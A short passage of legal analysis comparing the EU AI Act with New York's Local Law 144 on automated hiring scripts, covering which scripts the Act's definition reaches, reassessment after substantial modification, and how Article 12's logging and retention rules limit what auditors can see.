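As under the New York law, employers may argue that a simple script falls outside the definition. The Act's introductory text excludes systems based on rules defined only by people. The Act could therefore cover a script written by an agent but not one with the same rules written by a programmer, though no court seems to have decided this.

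The Act is stricter than Local Law 144 about new versions of the scripts it covers, because a substantial modification requires a new assessment before use. But Article 12 does not require a record of the branch that decided each case, so an employer might log only the time, the file and the score. An auditor could then see that an applicant scored zero, but would have to replay the application to find out that the script had never read it. An employer that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum can also show a yearly auditor only half of the year's decisions.
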